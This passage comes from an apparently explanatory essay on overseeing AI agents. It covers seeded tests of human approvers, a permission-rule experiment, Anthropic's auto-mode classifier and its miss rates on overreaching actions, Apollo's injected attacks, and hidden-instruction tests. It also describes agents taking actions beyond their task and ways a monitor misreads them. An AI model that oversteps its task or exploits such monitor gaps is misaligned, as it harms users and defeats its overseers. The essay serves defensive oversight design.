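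Reviewers may also learn to recognise tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. About 34 per cent looked wrong. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no attacker would put it, as with a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. Screeners might then start looking for signs of a test instead of threats.

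Familiarity can also inflate scores. Scores at the airport that Buser's group studied rose over the four years, but the group could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from seeing the same images again. They recommend replacing images that almost everyone catches.

The person approving an agent's actions could recognize a test by a folder name that nobody at the company uses, or by a request unrelated to the agent's current task. Good tests are based on the company's own near misses, use its real vendors and file names, and arrive while the agent is doing similar work.

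The company should also test at a steady rate. When Becker and colleagues added known targets to their search task, the additions helped mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback that came with them. If this applies to approvals, the benefit will probably fade once the tests stop, and a catch rate measured during one intensive month of testing will overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year.

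Seeded tests measure only what happens once a request reaches the approver. To test the whole checkpoint, the company needs something closer to the airport's covert tests. A colleague could hide a harmful instruction in a document that the agent will read on a copy of the company's systems, and see whether the harm occurs. This would also expose actions that never reach the approver and actions the agent takes despite a refusal.

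### Standing rules that leave the decision open

If an approver catches few bad requests, deciding in advance might work better. The permission experiment described earlier, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who had no professional software background. One group judged every action, another judged only the actions an AI model left to them, and the third first wrote an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule for each of four kinds of action.

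| | Approval of every action | Model selects the requests | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. Only 16 rules were "never" and 10 were "allow". No task in the simulated day required access to private information, so a "never" rule would have blocked both attempts to read it without interfering with any task. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for this access, and they then approved 70 per cent of the requests. They could not have known that no task would need the information.

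Participants also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day, they answered questions about how the assistant should handle particular actions. They later received 56 requests for actions for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of those requests. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so asking users how safe they feel would not have revealed the difference.

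Some of the seven actions that went beyond the task were harmless. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Leaving out that call does not change the order of the three conditions. Participants then approved 32 per cent of the requests they saw when they judged every action, 40 per cent when the model selected the requests, and 61 per cent when they had written rules.

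Some people joined the rules group later, without random assignment. Excluding them leaves only 16 people in the group, but it still blocked 25 percentage points less than the group that judged every action, so the later participants do not explain its weaker result. The difference between the rules and the model's selection is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

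Even a "never" rule works only if software recognises the actions it covers. In a separate test of the author's sorting software, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have covered.

A useful standing rule is narrow enough that the person who writes it can accept the same answer every time. "Never close an account that stores company data" settles the question of the backups, while "ask before deleting anything" does not. The experiment's write-up suggests that software could propose narrow rules based on repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient. This would save time, but if the user approved those messages without reading them, the rule would make their inattention permanent.

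### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer can apply the same scrutiny to the thousandth request as to the first. In March 2026, Anthropic described the one in Claude Code's auto mode. Actions that only read or search files run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which people can usually reverse. Most other actions go to an AI model called a classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders only the actions it flagged, reasoning step by step.

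On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the second look cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from about 7 to 17 per cent.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. Without this material, the classifier sometimes cannot distinguish a detail the agent looked up, such as the number of a job to cancel, from one the agent made up.

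The 17 per cent is nine misses out of 52, with a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 30 per cent. The sample contains only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangers nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

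In August, Anthropic reported a miss rate of 7 per cent, but on a different test, so the result does not show that the miss rate on real cases fell from 17 to 7 per cent. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of these attacks, and its miss rate across all of them fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, so the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks.

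Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and the sample included only users who had agreed to share their data.

These figures have a selection problem because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, and anyone who follows this advice will do their riskiest work outside auto mode. Counting only flagged sessions could also mislead. Suppose 63 out of 10,000 sessions in each mode contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of them. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 auto sessions, the share of flagged sessions that contain serious harm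 is 6.3 per cent in manual mode and 2.4 per cent in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe.

The tester study provides better evidence. People and the classifier judged the same commands, and the classifier caught far more of them. A test with hidden malicious instructions shows little about what the classifier adds, because although none of the 720 attacks succeeded in auto mode, fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

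### Who reviews the reviewer

Someone still has to check the automated reviewer, and reading a random sample of the actions it allows is a slow way to do this. If 6,000 daily actions include ten harmful ones and the reviewer misses 17 per cent of those, about 1.7 get through each day. A person who read 100 of the allowed actions every day would see a harmful one about every 35 days, and might not recognise it.

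Seeded tests are more practical when the reviewer is software, because it can process thousands of them without fatigue. The company should rerun them whenever the reviewer's model or settings change. People should also read every irreversible action the reviewer allows, if there are few enough, and turn each real miss into a new test. The classifier and the agent in Claude Code both run on Anthropic's models, so they might misread an instruction in the same way. Giving some of the same cases to another company's model would help reveal such shared errors.

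People also have to set the reviewer's limits. In Claude Code, users can specify which outside services the classifier should trust and what it should block. As with trading limits, adding a service to the trusted list deserves more care than approving any single transfer, and the agent must not be able to add one itself.

### A second approver

A company might instead require two people to approve each request. If each catches 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests, as the paid testers did, and they judge independently, then together they catch:

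*1 − (1 − 0.136)² = 0.25*

It would take 16 such people to catch 90 per cent. If their errors overlap so much that the second person catches only 5 per cent of what the first missed, two people together catch 18 per cent. Becker and colleagues note that experiments have produced conflicting results on whether having two people search reduces the misses that occur when targets are rare.

In April 2024, two people at Citigroup failed to notice that the bank was about to credit a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (2025) traces the error to four small payments that had got stuck after a sanctions check. The bank's technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The employee was supposed to delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field but did not.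 A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025), and the bank processed the transaction the next day.

Fortune (2025) reports that a third employee caught the error 90 minutes after it was posted. According to Quartz, the employee had noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

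The third employee was looking at different evidence from the other two, and may have been no more careful. An extra $81 trillion is much easier to notice in a bank's balances than as a row of zeros on an unfamiliar screen. A second approver is therefore most useful if they work from a separate source. At Citigroup, the second official could have typed the amount from the original payment instruction without seeing the first entry, and software could have compared the two. A hard limit on the amount would have been simpler still, since no genuine payment comes near $81 trillion.

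### How often an agent should stop to ask

When a request comes also affects how useful it is. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a trip. When the final result was wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first mistake, corrected it and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

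The researchers then built a model that chooses when to check so as to minimise the total time. If the agent gets step *i* right with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that *n* steps in a row are all correct is:

*p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*

An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 steps only 21 per cent of the time. The model compares the time a check takes with the time the user would otherwise spend finding and redoing mistakes. Checks should therefore be frequent where the agent often makes mistakes or its work takes a long time to redo, and rare where checking is slow.

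In a simulation with 48 participants, checks placed by the model reduced completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The experiment did not compare them with a check after every step.

The model also assumes that people's checks are always right. In the earlier observations, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. More importantly, the model measures time and assumes that the agent can redo any step that goes wrong. That suits an agent filling a shopping cart, but redoing a step can't restore the backups once a vendor has erased them. An irreversible action needs a check immediately before it, even if a time-saving schedule would put the check elsewhere.

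### Choosing who decides

A company can work through these steps for each kind of action its agent might take:

1. If no legitimate task needs the action, remove the agent's ability to take it.
2. If someone can fully undo the action before it hurts anybody, let the agent go ahead and keep a record. Test that the undo works.
3. If the action is irreversible but the possible loss is small, use a narrow standing rule or an automated reviewer. Count repeated losses together, because a £5 mistake made 10,000 times costs £50,000.
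4. If the loss could be large and waiting for an answer would make it worse, decide in advance what the software should do.
5. If there is time to ask, give the decision to a person who knows something relevant that the software does not, and show them the evidence they need.
6. If nobody has such knowledge, do not rely on an approval. Limit the possible loss, delay the effect until someone can check the result, or keep the task away from the agent.

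| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible loss | Is there time to ask? | What a person may know | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in a project with saved versions | Yes | A few minutes' work | Yes | Little that matters | The agent, with a record |
| Cancel a design tool | Yes, for £40 | £40 | Yes | A new colleague will need it | The agent, after the manager has seen the plan |
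| Cancel the backup service | No | £100,000 | Yes | Which files exist nowhere else | The manager, with the vendor's warning on screen |
| Isolate a laptop that may contain an intruder | Yes | £50 if the alarm is false | No | Whether the activity was legitimate | A standing rule, with review afterwards |
| Pay a new supplier | Often not | The whole payment | Yes | Whether the goods arrived | The person who ordered them, within a hard limit |
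| Publish customer records | No | Very large | Yes | No legitimate reason to do it | Nobody, because the agent has no access |

The fifth step is the most likely to rule out an approval that looks sensible. A senior manager may know less about a supplier than the warehouse worker who unpacked the delivery. In coding, users know what they meant by their instructions, and most of the mistakes Anthropic examined in Claude Code's classifier came from misjudging that meaning. A good approval request would ask about it directly, for example "Does cleaning up the pull request include overwriting its history?" Users can answer this from what they already know, whereas "Allow this command?" requires them to work out what the command does.

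The company then has to test whether the chosen person catches bad requests, and change the arrangement if they do not. If the office manager still refuses only 13 per cent of seeded cancellations after 300 tests, the company should remove the agent's login to the backup service and have a person handle any cancellation by hand.
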